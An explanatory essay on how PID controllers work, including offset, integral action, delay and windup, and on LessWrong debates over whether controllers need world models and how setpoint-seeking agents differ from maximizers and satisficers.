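# The PID controller as a model of AI goals that seek a setpoint and do not maximize

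## How a PID controller holds a quantity at its setpoint

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a device, or often a few lines of software, that holds a measured quantity at a chosen value. Cruise control uses one to keep a car at a set speed, and refineries and paper mills use them to control temperatures, pressures and flows. The controller compares the measurement with the chosen value and adjusts how hard it pushes according to the difference. It does not weigh alternative courses of action. On the usual account, it also has no world model, meaning an internal structure whose parts relate to one another as parts of the world do and that could be used for prediction.

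Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns maximizers, agents that choose whichever action they expect to make some quantity as large as possible. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites devoted largely to AI safety, have cited PID controllers and simpler ones such as thermostats as evidence that goal-directed behaviour requires neither maximization nor a world model. Two properties of a PID controller are easy to confuse. It has a target value, and exceeding it is as much a failure as falling short. It also follows a fixed rule that reacts to measurements and does not search over plans. A capable planner with the goal of keeping a room at 20° would have the same kind of target but would not follow a fixed rule.

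The method came from work on ship steering. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) describes how Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer, published an analysis of the three-term rule in 1922 while preparing an automatic helm for the battleship New Mexico. According to *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993), two American instrument makers, Taylor and Foxboro, began selling general-purpose controllers with all three terms in 1939. A much-cited 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper found that 97% of those used for routine regulation were PID. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026) reports that PID still runs the overwhelming majority of routine regulation loops in the process industries.

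### The loop and the formula

A controller can regulate a room's temperature with a heater and a thermometer. The temperature is the controlled variable, and its target value, here 20°, is the setpoint. The error, e, is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, so a room at 17° has an error of 3°. The controller uses the error to compute an output, u, which sets the heater. The heater changes the temperature, the thermometer measures it again, and the controller calculates a new error. This cycle is the feedback loop. Anything outside the loop that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as an open window or a cold night, is a disturbance.

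Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, give the rule that turns error into output:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the error accumulated over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Three constants called gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, set the weight of each term. An engineer chooses the gains, which stay fixed in the basic controller.

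To see what each term does, give the room some numbers. Let its temperature T obey

dT/dt = u − 0.1(T − 10)

with time in hours. The heater's output u is in degrees per hour, meaning the rate at which it would warm the room if no heat escaped. The outside air is at 10°, and each hour the room loses a tenth of the gap between inside and outside. At 20° that loss is 1° per hour, so the heater must supply exactly 1° per hour to keep the room there. Its limit is 3° per hour. None of these facts about the room appears in the PID formula, which contains only the error and the three gains.

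### Why proportional control stops short

With the proportional term alone and Kp set to 0.4, a room that begins at 10° has an error of 10°, so the formula gives 4° per hour, which is more than the heater can produce. The heater therefore runs at full power until the room reaches 12.5°, then its output falls in proportion to the error. Meanwhile, the room loses heat faster as it warms. At 18°, the error of 2° yields 0.8° per hour, which exactly offsets the losses, so the temperature settles 2° below the setpoint.

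A higher gain helps, but only up to a point. With Kp at 0.9 the room settles at 19°. In general the resting point is where Kp·e equals 0.1(10 − e), which gives

e = 1/(Kp + 0.1)

and no finite gain makes that zero. At Kp = 9.9 the room would still sit a tenth of a degree low, and the heater would be at full power whenever the room was more than about 0.3° too cold. The reason lies in the rule and has little to do with the particular room. Under purely proportional control, zero error means zero output. A room at 20° with cold air outside needs heat, so some error has to remain in order to produce it. Engineers call the remainder steady-state error, or offset.

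Minorsky had found the same thing in ship steering. A helm that sets the rudder angle from the ship's deviation from its course and its rate of turn damps out a passing disturbance well enough, but Bennett reports that in a steady wind the ship settles at a constant angle off course. Minorsky called such steering devices "unpractical" for that reason.

Adding a constant 1° per hour to the proportional term makes the example room settle at 20°, but only until the weather changes. If the outside air falls to 5°, the room settles at 19°. Choosing the right constant requires knowing exactly how the process responds to its input, and Åström and Murray observe that engineers usually do not know this. Operators of early controllers adjusted the constant by hand, which they called resetting.

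### Integral action

The integral term does the resetting automatically. Suppose the room has settled at 18° under proportional control with Kp = 0.4, and someone switches on integral action with Ki = 0.05. The 2° error starts to accumulate. After an hour the stored error is close to 2 degree-hours, which adds about 0.1° per hour to the heater's output. The room warms slightly and the error shrinks, so the stored error keeps growing, but more slowly. After ten hours the room is within 0.8° of the setpoint, and after a day it is within about 0.1°.

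The room settles at 20° with a stored error of 20 degree-hours. Multiplied by Ki, this supplies 1° of heating per hour, exactly what the room loses. The proportional term is now zero, so all the heating comes from accumulated past error. If the outside air then falls to 5°, the room cools for a while, the stored error rises to 30 degree-hours, and the temperature returns to 20°. The stored error ends up tracking how cold it is outside, even though the controller has no outdoor thermometer. Whether that makes it a rudimentary model of the world is disputed.

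This result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Åström and Murray prove it by supposing that the output and the error both settle to constant values. If the constant error were not zero, its integral would grow without end, and the output could not stay constant. So the error must be zero. The proof does not require the process to be linear or its behaviour to stay the same over time, but it does assume that a steady state exists, and this assumption can be badly wrong.

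Recht, in *The Best Things in Life Are Model Free*, illustrates the practical appeal of integral action with an espresso machine. The owner wants water at precisely 203° Fahrenheit but has no differential equation that models the entire kitchen. Integral action can hold the water at that temperature without one, provided the loop settles. Recht also notes that, on a computer, pure integral control means adding a small multiple of the current error to the previous output at every step. If the measured quantity is the slope of some function and the setpoint is zero, this procedure is gradient descent, the family of methods engineers use to train most machine-learning models.

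### The derivative term, and what delay does

The integral term's stored error builds up and drains away slowly, so a large Ki can carry the temperature past the setpoint and back several times. The derivative term counteracts this. While a cold room is warming, its error is falling, so de/dt is negative and the derivative term reduces the heater's output. If a room is at 19.5°, half a degree below the setpoint, and rising by 1° per hour, then with Kp = 0.4 and Kd = 0.2 the proportional term contributes 0.2° per hour and the derivative term −0.2°. The derivative term cancels the heating that the remaining error would have produced, because at its current rate the room will cover that half degree in half an hour anyway.

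The derivative term acts like a damper on a door, which resists motion and does nothing once the door is still. Åström and Murray show that the proportional and derivative terms together amount to proportional control of the error expected a time Kd/Kp ahead (half an hour in the example), assuming the error keeps changing at its current rate. But Minorsky stressed that no method of rudder control anticipates a disturbance, since the ship has to begin turning before any method can act.

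Many engineers leave out the derivative term because it amplifies measurement noise, whose small, fast fluctuations have steep slopes. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in the Chinese province of Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three.

Where the derivative term earns its keep is in processes that respond late. Anyone who has stood under a shower with long pipes knows the problem. The water is too cold, so the bather turns up the hot tap. Nothing happens, so the bather turns it further, and a few seconds later the water is scalding. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, writes this as

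dT/dt = −k·T(t − d)

where T is now the difference between the water's temperature and the ideal one, d is the delay, and k measures how strongly the bather reacts. What happens depends only on the product k·d. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the temperature settles smoothly. Between that and π/2, about 1.57, it swings above and below the ideal but settles in the end, and above π/2 it never does. With a delay of five seconds, a bather who changes the temperature each second by less than about 7% of the error gets a smooth approach. One who changes it by more than about 31% gets alternating ice and fire. Every single correction is in the right direction. The trouble is that each one answers a temperature that is already five seconds old.

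The heated room behaves the same way once it has a delay. So far it has had none, and Pachner, Otta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* that no finite gain can destabilize a process this simple, but with any dead time, a high enough gain can. Suppose the heat takes two hours to reach the room. With proportional control at Kp = 0.4, the temperature still settles. At Kp = 0.9, the setting that gave the smaller offset, it oscillates around its resting point, and the oscillations grow until the heater's limits cap them.

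Several lags in a row can harm control as much as a pure delay. For a standard test process with three lags in a row, Åström and Murray find that proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave offsets of 50%, 33% and 17% of the intended change. The response oscillates more with each increase in gain, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable. The same trade-off appears in *Process Control*, a University of Cambridge engineering laboratory exercise on a shower heater, where more gain improves the control "up to a point".

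One example of the derivative term's use comes from rayon manufacture in the 1930s, when the Taylor company was struggling to control the temperature of cellulose. The cellulose turned fluffy as machinery worked it, and the fluff insulated the thermometer, which delayed the readings and made the controller oscillate. Ralph Clarridge, an engineer, remembered that a restriction in one of the controller's air lines had once produced a sharp kick when the setpoint changed suddenly. Taylor tried the restriction on the cellulose plant in March 1935, and it worked. The company named the effect "pre-act", and Bennett identifies it as true derivative action.

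Tuning, or choosing the gains, therefore aims to get close to the setpoint quickly without causing oscillation. In the 1940s, J. G. Ziegler and N. B. Nichols published a famous tuning method that causes oscillation deliberately. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms, raises Kp until the loop just keeps oscillating, and records that critical gain and the period of the oscillation. For a full PID controller, the engineer then sets Kp to 60% of the critical gain and uses the period to set the other two terms. Åström and Murray consider the resulting loops too fragile. According to Pachner and colleagues, most engineers still tune by eye, by making a step change in the setpoint, looking at the response and changing a gain.

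Even a well-tuned loop can drift towards instability as the thing it controls wears out, and good control can hide the drift. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, flew drones with progressively shortened propeller blades. (Drone controllers are more elaborate than a single PID loop, but they also depend on feedback.) With 10% of the blade tip gone, one drone flew almost exactly like an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

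### Windup

The proof that integral action removes the error assumed a steady state. Suppose a fault now caps the heater at 0.8° per hour. The room, which had been resting at 20° with a stored error of 20 degree-hours, begins to cool towards 18°, the warmest temperature the weakened heater can sustain. As the stored error grows, the formula yields a larger output, but the heater is saturated, meaning it is at its limit and cannot deliver the extra heat. The loop is broken in the sense that the controller's calculations no longer affect the room, but the stored error keeps growing.

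After a little over 18 hours, the stored error has grown by 20 degree-hours, to 40. The room is at about 18.3°, and the formula gives nearly 2.7° per hour. Someone then repairs the heater, and the room returns to 20° in little more than an hour. The error is now zero, but the integral term alone still drives the heater at about 2° per hour, twice what the room loses, so the temperature keeps rising. It peaks near 21.6° about five and a half hours after the repair, and a day after the repair it is still 0.2° too high. The unmodified controller cannot avoid this overshoot, because it can settle only when the stored error is back at 20 degree-hours. Only negative error reduces the sum, so the room must first run too hot by a net 20 degree-hours.

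This is windup, and longer faults make it much worse. If the heater had stayed at 0.8° per hour for five days, the stored error would have reached 240 degree-hours. After the repair, the controller, with the same gains that gave smooth behaviour before, would have run the heater at full power for about eleven hours, continuing long after the room had passed 20°, and the temperature would have peaked at around 33°.

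*PID Control*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook *Advanced PID Control*, lists large disturbances and large setpoint changes as causes of integral windup, in addition to faults. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control climbing a hill too steep for full throttle to hold its speed. The controller accumulates error during the climb, so the car overshoots its set speed before settling.

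The crudest remedy is to limit the integral. In the example room, a natural limit is 60 degree-hours, since that much stored error is enough to run the heater at its full 3° per hour. This limit would have prevented the worst of the five-day failure but would not have helped with the 18-hour fault, in which the stored error never got near 60. A limit of 25 would have taken effect during that fault, but the controller could then no longer hold 20° when the outside air was below 7.5°, and the old offset would return.

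A more selective method, conditional integration, stops adding up error under certain conditions, such as when the actuator (the heater, motor or valve that does the work) is at its limit. *PID Control* warns that this simple version can leave the controller stuck at a non-zero error if the integral is large when the adding stops. A better version stops adding only when the actuator is at its limit and the new error would push the output further past it. In the 18-hour fault, that rule would have frozen the stored error at 20 degree-hours from the start, and after the repair the room would have overshot by about 0.2°, compared with 1.6° under the plain controller.

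Back-calculation goes further and corrects the integral while the actuator is saturated. The controller takes the difference between the output its formula gives and the output the actuator delivers, multiplies it by a further gain, and feeds the result back into the integral. When nothing is saturated, the difference is zero and so is the correction. During saturation, the correction moves the integral towards a value that keeps the computed output near the limit. With a correction gain of 0.5 and the room stuck at 18°, the computed output would level off at 1° per hour, whereas without the correction it would keep rising by 0.1° per hour every hour. With the correction, the heater responds soon after the error changes sign. If the correction gain is too high, however, a burst of measurement noise can accidentally reset the integral.

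Conditional integration and back-calculation both need information about the actuator, which can come from a sensor on the actuator or from a small mathematical model of its limits inside the controller. In the example, a model built for a working heater would put the limit at 3° per hour. The computed output never got that high during the 18-hour fault, so the controller would have detected no saturation and would have wound up exactly as before. Only a measurement of the heat actually delivered would have revealed the fault.

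## Whether a controller can pursue a goal without a model of the world

In his 2009 LessWrong essay "Without models", Richard Kennaway argued that control does not require a model, though he accepted that engineers can build controllers that contain one. His examples were the room thermostat and the cruise control, which bring about a chosen result despite interference. He argued that neither contains a model of what it controls, any information about the disturbances it resists, or any predictions. He offered them as counterexamples to the belief, held by many of the site's readers, that any reliable success in steering the world must rest on something like Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and revises them as evidence arrives.

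The answer depends on what counts as a model. Kennaway defines a model as signals inside the controller that the designer has arranged to relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. A thermostat's designer has to know that heating warms a room, so that the switch closes when the room is too cold rather than too hot. The designer also has to provide a strong enough heater. Nothing in the finished thermostat represents either fact. A cruise control has a speed reading and a rule for moving the throttle, but no signal that represents the slope of the road, the headwind or the number of passengers. Engineers choose its gains with the car's engine in mind, but Kennaway would not call the gains a model of the engine, because they are only constants in the rule.

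Kennaway's most elaborate example was a simulated walking robot, whose six-legged version runs on 44 proportional controllers. It crosses uneven ground, finds food by comparing the scent at its two antennae, and stays upright in a simulated wind. No variable in its control program represents the wind or the terrain ahead, but people who watched it go round a hill to reach food tended to assume it had planned the route. Kennaway did grant that the robot has one model, of its own geometry, which it uses to calculate where its feet are from its joint angles and limb lengths.

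He expected readers to answer that such devices have an implicit model. He rejected the phrase, arguing that "implicit" here is "indistinguishable from 'not'" and that one might as well call a hammer a model of a nail.

### Mutual information and the designer's knowledge

Silas Barta, another LessWrong writer, proposed a much looser test, under which a controller has a model of its environment if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the state of one shortens the description of the other. A thermostat passes because its reading indicates the room's approximate temperature. By this test, Kennaway had shown only that a controller can do without information about most of its surroundings.

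Kennaway replied that Barta had changed the meaning of "model". He searched Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, and found that nearly every use of the word that he sampled had the structural sense. His better argument was that a thermometer shares as much information with the room as a thermostat does, yet controls nothing. The thermostat differs in having a rule (on below one temperature, off above another), and nothing in the room corresponds to that rule.

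That seems right for thermostats. Mutual information is common, and even a stone on a sunny windowsill has some. But the reply works less well for a controller with integral action, where the number that carries the information is not a sensor reading. Kennaway illustrates the difficulty in an earlier essay, in which a person uses a mouse to hold a mark steady on a screen while a computer adds a drifting disturbance that it never displays. The mouse position has a correlation of about −0.99 with the hidden disturbance, and almost none with the position of the mark that the person is watching. Any controller that cancels a disturbance well will show something similar, because its output has to mirror the disturbance. Information about the disturbance therefore gets into the loop even if no sensor measures it.

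Other commenters argued that a thermostat depends on its designer's reasoning, just as a person who succeeds by following a cleverer friend's instructions depends on the friend's. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model, but the designing is over by the time the device runs, and anyone who wants to know how the device works has to look at what is in it.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. If someone connected the example room's controller to a cooler by mistake, a room slightly below 20° would get colder and colder, because the sign of the rule is right only for a device that warms. In that sense, the rule contains a fact about heaters. But the controller cannot examine that fact, draw a conclusion from it or correct it, which is what a model is ordinarily for.

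### Rayhawk's Bayesian controller

One commenter defended implicit models as useful for diagnosing faults. When a device misbehaves, an engineer can ask under what conditions its design would make sense, then look for the one that doesn't hold. Steve Rayhawk gave this idea some mathematical content by describing conditions under which a PID controller may be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent reasoning perfectly from the same evidence could do better on average.

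The conditions are demanding. The process must be linear and second-order, with constant coefficients, and the controller must be able to steer it to any state. The disturbances must be white noise, meaning random pushes with no pattern from one moment to the next, and the measurements must contain no noise. The quantity to minimize must be the squared error added up over unlimited time. The agent must also expect the setpoint to wander like a continuous random walk plus the running total of another such walk. Rayhawk, who claimed no training in control theory, thought these conditions were sufficient but not necessary.

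Suppose these conditions hold, and an ideal Bayesian agent takes over from the PID controller halfway through. According to Rayhawk, the agent would perform as well with only the controller's internal state, the current measurement and the setpoint as it would with a full record of past readings. The relevant knowledge is partly in the state of the process and partly in the integral term. One could set either the agent's beliefs or the controller's state from the other and lose nothing that affects the output. Rayhawk then asked Kennaway whether, of two controllers that always act identically, only the one with separate, identifiable parts for its beliefs has a model.

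Rayhawk's argument also undercuts one of Kennaway's reasons for thinking that a cruise control has no model, which is that it does not detect changes in the car it drives. A Bayesian agent that began completely certain of the car's characteristics would not detect such changes either, though it plainly has a model, so failure to adapt is poor evidence that a model is absent.

However, the equivalence is looser than it appears. As Rayhawk noted, the same linear controller can be optimal for several different problems. One must first decide what the controller is meant to minimize and how its setpoint will behave before working out what it implicitly assumes about disturbances.

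The same stored error can arise under different conditions. Suppose a perfectly insulated room has a setpoint that rises by 0.2° every hour. With proportional control at Kp = 0.4, the temperature trails the setpoint by 0.5° indefinitely. Rayhawk would describe this as an incorrect implicit prediction that the setpoint will, on average, stay where it is. Adding integral action with Ki = 0.05 removes the lag. The stored error settles at 4 degree-hours, which supplies the required 0.2° per hour. In the leaky room of the earlier example, the same 4 degree-hours would have offset a heat loss. Rayhawk conceded something close to this point, that the controller's state preserves only what the agent knows about the difference between future setpoints and the delayed effects of past disturbances, not everything it knows about each. That is enough to choose the next output, but not to determine whether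 the setpoint is rising or the room is losing heat.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a result in control theory that Francis and Wonham published in 1976, seems to contradict Kennaway. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its central claim: under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside influences does so because it contains a model of whatever generates those influences and can use the model to produce signals that counteract them.

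For a constant disturbance, the generator is about as simple as a generator can be. It is something that stays the same. An integrator with zero error also stays the same, while still supplying an output. This is why perfect rejection of a constant disturbance requires an integrator in the loop, and why proportional control alone leaves an offset. In the example room, once everything has settled, the stored error obeys

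stored error = 2 × (20 − outside temperature)

which matches the two values found earlier, for outside air at 10° and at 5°.

A periodic disturbance shows that the principle is not trivial. If the outside temperature swings 5° above and below its average every 24 hours, a controller with Kp = 0.4 and Ki = 0.05 leaves the room swinging by about 1° each way, and this never improves. To cancel the swing completely, the controller would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period. An oscillator has at least two changing quantities, and these would relate to each other as the level of the outdoor cycle relates to its rate of change. Kennaway's definition would count that as a model. The plain integrator is a borderline case because it has only one quantity, which mirrors one other quantity.

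Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from the states of the modelled system onto the states of the modelling system. Advancing the world one step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then advancing the model one step. They list three assumptions behind the standard result. The first is that the controller eventually succeeds from every starting state. The second is that, once it has succeeded, it runs without responding to what it controls. This is a strong assumption, and it fails whenever a controller has to keep correcting for noise. The third, which they find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without the third assumption, the controller models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone. They also distinguish the map, which is part of a theorist's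 description, from an internal model that is an actual mechanism inside the controller.

The principle also doesn't contradict much of Kennaway's evidence, because it concerns perfect regulation. Thermostats let the temperature move between two limits, and proportional controllers usually leave an offset.

### PID control as inference

Active inference, a theory of brain function from neuroscience, also bears on this dispute. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how its sensations arise, and acts to make its sensations match the model's predictions. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) reports that Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley derived PID control as a special case of active inference with a simple linear generative model.

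Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated a block on a frictionless surface that had to come to rest at a target point. Their first controller used an accurate model of the block to estimate its position and velocity, and computed its push from those estimates. When the simulation added an outside force missing from this model, the estimates went wrong and the block moved away from the target. Their active-inference controller coped with unknown forces through a mechanism equivalent to integral control.

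Its generative model was false. It described a block that an imaginary spring pulls back to the target while an imaginary damper slows it down. The simulated world contained no spring and no damper. The controller supplied the forces that made the block behave as if they were there. So the derivation does attribute a model to the controller, but the model describes how the world would behave if the goal were being met. A person could accept all the mathematics and still agree with Kennaway that the controller has no model of the process it controls. The comparison even helps him a little, since the controller with the accurate but incomplete model did worse. (Engineers can add integral action to that kind of controller too, and Baltieri and Buckley attribute its failure to the lack of some such mechanism.)

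### The good regulator theorem

The result people cite most often against Kennaway's view comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they hoped to found a theoretical neurology on the result, since the brain is also a regulator.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much more modest. A system is in some state S, a regulator produces an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already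 more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All its actions in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. If several actions do so, choosing among them at random adds needless complexity. Without that randomness, the action is a fixed function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish the claim in their paper's title, even in its own terms, because it allows for equally good regulators that are not models, which they describe as "unnecessarily complex". The LessWrong post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Low entropy is also an odd standard for control, since a thermostat that held every room at exactly 40° would score as well as one that held it at 20°.

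Kennaway has complained that he cannot match the theorem's terms to any control system he can think of, including the thermostat. Conant and Ashby's paper partly explains why. It distinguishes regulation by error, which responds only once the outcome has begun to go wrong, from regulation by cause, which responds directly to the disturbance. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but its skin usually detects cold air first, so it can respond before the blood has cooled at all. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and then chiefly consider regulation by cause. Thermostats and PID controllers regulate by error, and the theorem extends to them only in a weaker form.

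John Wentworth reviewed and repaired Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He observed that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model. Conant and Ashby had shown that a simple optimal regulator acts as if it first worked out the state and then chose an action, but not that it does so internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, extends the result to regulators with imperfect information and notes that this theorem also constrains what a regulator does but leaves its internal structure open. When a reader asked for a practical example, the writer replied that the setup was a toy model.

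Wentworth's own version does describe what happens inside the regulator, but it requires stronger conditions. The regulator first sees some data, stores a summary and discards the rest. It then receives a second input, which in effect selects the game it has to play, and it must act optimally using only the summary and that input. The summary must be as small as possible, and the possible games must be varied enough that, whenever two sets of data warrant different beliefs about the system, at least one game calls for different play. The regulator therefore needs different summaries for data that warrant different beliefs, or it would play some game badly, and the same summary for data that warrant the same beliefs, or it would store more than it needs. The summaries correspond one to one with the beliefs that an ideal Bayesian would hold, so it seems fair to call the summary a model.

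A PID controller meets part of this description, because it compresses its whole history of errors into one number. But it can do essentially one task, and it adjusts to even a slight variation by trial and error. If the room's setpoint moves from 20° to 22° with 10° air outside, the heater must eventually supply 1.2° per hour, which takes a stored error of 24 degree-hours. The controller can't work out that figure from the 20 degree-hours it already has. The room has to fall short of the setpoint by a net 4 degree-hours before the integral reaches 24. Someone who knew the outside temperature and how fast the room loses heat could calculate the answer at once.

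A more recent theorem partly supports both sides of the argument. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as sensory input arrives. The theorem covers every regulator, including thermostats. But the observer chooses the interpretation, a different observer might choose another, and the model may be trivial. Suppose the acceptable range is 19° to 25° and the weather never changes. A heater with no thermometer, stuck at 1° per hour, would then qualify as a good regulator of the example room. An observer could credit it with a single, unchanging belief that the room is somewhere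 in that range. If that belief counts as a model, Kennaway was wrong to say that controllers need none, but this does little to weaken his argument.

### What one stored number can do

Kennaway's position is strongest for the robot's proportional controllers, which store nothing, and needs some qualification for integral action. An integral controller's stored error carries information about a disturbance that no sensor measures, and in steady conditions it does so exactly. On Kennaway's definition, this is at most a model with one part. He allowed that such things could be called trivial models, but added that they do not explain how a controller works. That is true of the thermostat, but the stored error does explain how integral action works, because it holds the room at 20° once the current error is zero.

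Still, the stored error corresponds to the outside temperature only while the rest of the system works normally. During the 18-hour heater fault described earlier, the stored error climbed to 40 degree-hours while the air outside stayed at 10°. The formula for steady conditions would convert that total to an outside temperature of 0°. A person with even a crude model of the room would consider other explanations, such as a broken heater or an open window. The controller adds the effects of every cause into one total and cannot separate them.

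The integral term's value reflects how much heat the room has needed and gives no indication of whether the night will get colder. Kennaway's claim that controllers need no predictions is true of thermostats, but a full PID controller does make a forecast of a kind, through its derivative term. *Control System Design*, a lecture slide deck by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes this as prediction by linear extrapolation and contrasts it with more advanced controllers that predict using a mathematical model. The extrapolation gives the same result whether the heater is about to run at full power or switch off. Planning requires a separate forecast for each of those options, which a PID controller cannot produce.

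## How seeking a setpoint differs from maximizing and satisficing

In 2015 a LessWrong writer known as Vaniver ended a three-part sequence on control theory by calling controllers a third class of intentional agents. He distinguished them from maximizers and from satisficers, which get a quantity to a threshold and do not care about raising it further. In the discussion under the post he wrote all three as formulas. In each, x is the quantity of interest, u is the effort the agent spends, and f is the way the world turns effort into results:

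- Maximizer: make x as large as possible, where x = f(u).
- Satisficer: make u as small as possible, provided that x = f(u) is at least x_min.
- Controller: set u = k(r − x), where r is the setpoint.

The first two are problems that an agent must solve by searching for the best u, which takes some knowledge of f. The third is a rule that computes u from the latest measurement and does not contain f.

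### Three agents in one room

In the example room, with the outside air at 10°, a constant heater output of u degrees per hour eventually brings the temperature to 10 + 10u. The maximizer runs the heater at its limit of 3° per hour, and the room reaches 40°. A satisficer with a threshold of 19° runs the heater at 0.9° per hour, and the room reaches 19°. The proportional controller with a setpoint of 20° and Kp = 0.4 settles at 18°, with the heater at 0.8° per hour, as explained earlier.

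The differences grow when the weather changes. Suppose a negative output makes the heater cool the room, at up to 3° per hour.

| Outside air | Maximizer | Satisficer (at least 19°) | Proportional controller (setpoint 20°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 40°, output 3 | 19°, output 0.9 | 18°, output 0.8 |
| 5° | 35°, output 3 | 19°, output 1.4 | 17°, output 1.2 |
| 30° | 60°, output 3 | 30°, output 0 | 22°, output −0.8 |

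The satisficer's figures depend on it knowing the outside temperature. If it kept supplying 0.9° of heat per hour after the air outside fell to 5°, the room would settle at 14°. The controller reaches 17° without that information.

On the hot day, the satisficer does nothing, because 30° is well above its threshold, while the controller works to cool the room back down. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes the same distinction for models of hunger and other drives. If any distance from an ideal internal state is penalized, an overfed agent works its way back towards the ideal, but if only the shortfall is penalized, it has no reason to make itself hungrier.

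Vaniver's satisficer also avoids unnecessary effort, which is unusual. He noted that satisficers in general aim only to reach the threshold, regardless of effort. One could leave the heater at full power and the room at 40°, since that also meets the threshold.

P. J. Eby, another LessWrong writer, saw no need for a third class. Eby considered a controller to be a satisficer that tries to bring the distance from the desired value down to an acceptable level. People and animals do this for many quantities at once, including effort, and Eby thought this left nothing for a new concept to explain.

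Eby's objection works fairly well for a controller with integral action. On a cold day, this controller brings the room to exactly 20° with 1° per hour of heating, as would a lazy satisficer whose goal was zero distance from 20°. The objection works less well for the proportional controller, which stops 2° short even though the heater has plenty of power left. Even with x redefined, the satisficer has to solve a problem to choose its effort, while the controller follows a rule.

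Vaniver suggested the name "proportioners" for agents whose effort matches the size of the error, and illustrated the idea with an anecdote from a workshop on AI and ethics. A researcher there described a simulated robot that would save a person from falling into a hole whenever it could find a plan that worked. An earlier audience had asked why the robot didn't at least try when it knew it would fail. Vaniver thought this question would make no sense to a maximizer or a satisficer, but that a proportioner responds to the size of the problem and not to the chance of success. Eby replied that people try in hopeless cases for ordinary reasons, such as doubt that the case is hopeless or embarrassment at standing by. Eby's account seems to explain people better, though Vaniver's describes a thermostat well.

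### Destroying the sun, or buying umbrellas

Vaniver kept controllers separate mainly because they lead to different predictions. In a conversation he recalled about an AI in charge of street lighting, someone suggested that the AI might destroy the sun to stop the street from being too bright. Vaniver suggested that it might buy some umbrellas instead, as a more proportionate response. He pointed out that "proportionate" is literally true under a linear feedback rule, because the control effort is proportional to the gap between the measured light and the setpoint. He expected local controllers to have mostly local effects.

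The outcome here is modest because the controller has a short, fixed list of actuators and a rule that cannot add to the list. Proportionality contributes less to this than it seems to. Street lamps give perhaps 10 lux at ground level and direct sunlight about 100,000, so at noon the error is roughly ten thousand times the setpoint. A proportional rule would put up every umbrella it controlled, and would stop there only because it controls nothing else.

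Vaniver expected superhuman intelligence to rely heavily on numerical optimization. He cautioned that even if control systems set the objective, an optimizer might choose which correction to apply, and that we should then return to conservative assumptions about its power. One reason he gave is that genetic algorithms and similar methods often find solutions in places that looked unpromising to their designers. Another is that an actuator can be less simple than it looks. For example, a cable that carries plain text to human readers gives access to whatever those readers can do.

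### Whether every controller is secretly a maximizer

A common objection is that these distinctions are only a choice of description, since any behaviour maximizes some function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a version associated with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 if the creature does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. A heater stuck at 1° per hour and a PID controller each maximize a function defined the same way.

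Vaniver answered by distinguishing a strong sense of utility maximization from a weak one. In the strong sense, an agent has a known function for valuing consequences and simulates the future to find the action that scores best. In the weak sense, an observer watches what the agent does and calls that the maximizing action. He considered only the strong sense useful for prediction. The weak sense is clearly no use for predicting the twitching creature, because one must already know all of its behaviour to write down its utility function.

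Some weak descriptions are much better than that, though. The example controller, once settled, behaves exactly like an agent that minimizes

(T − 20)² + 25u²

that is, squared error plus a charge for effort. If the outside air is at temperature a, a constant output u brings the room to T = a + 10u. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to u is zero:

20(T − 20) + 50u = 0

This rearranges to u = 0.4(20 − T), which is the controller's rule. So the description correctly gives 18° when the outside air is at 10° and 17° when it is at 5°, and it would work in any weather that kept the heater within its limits. Rayhawk's result that a PID controller can be Bayes-optimal under narrow conditions is a more sophisticated description of the same kind.

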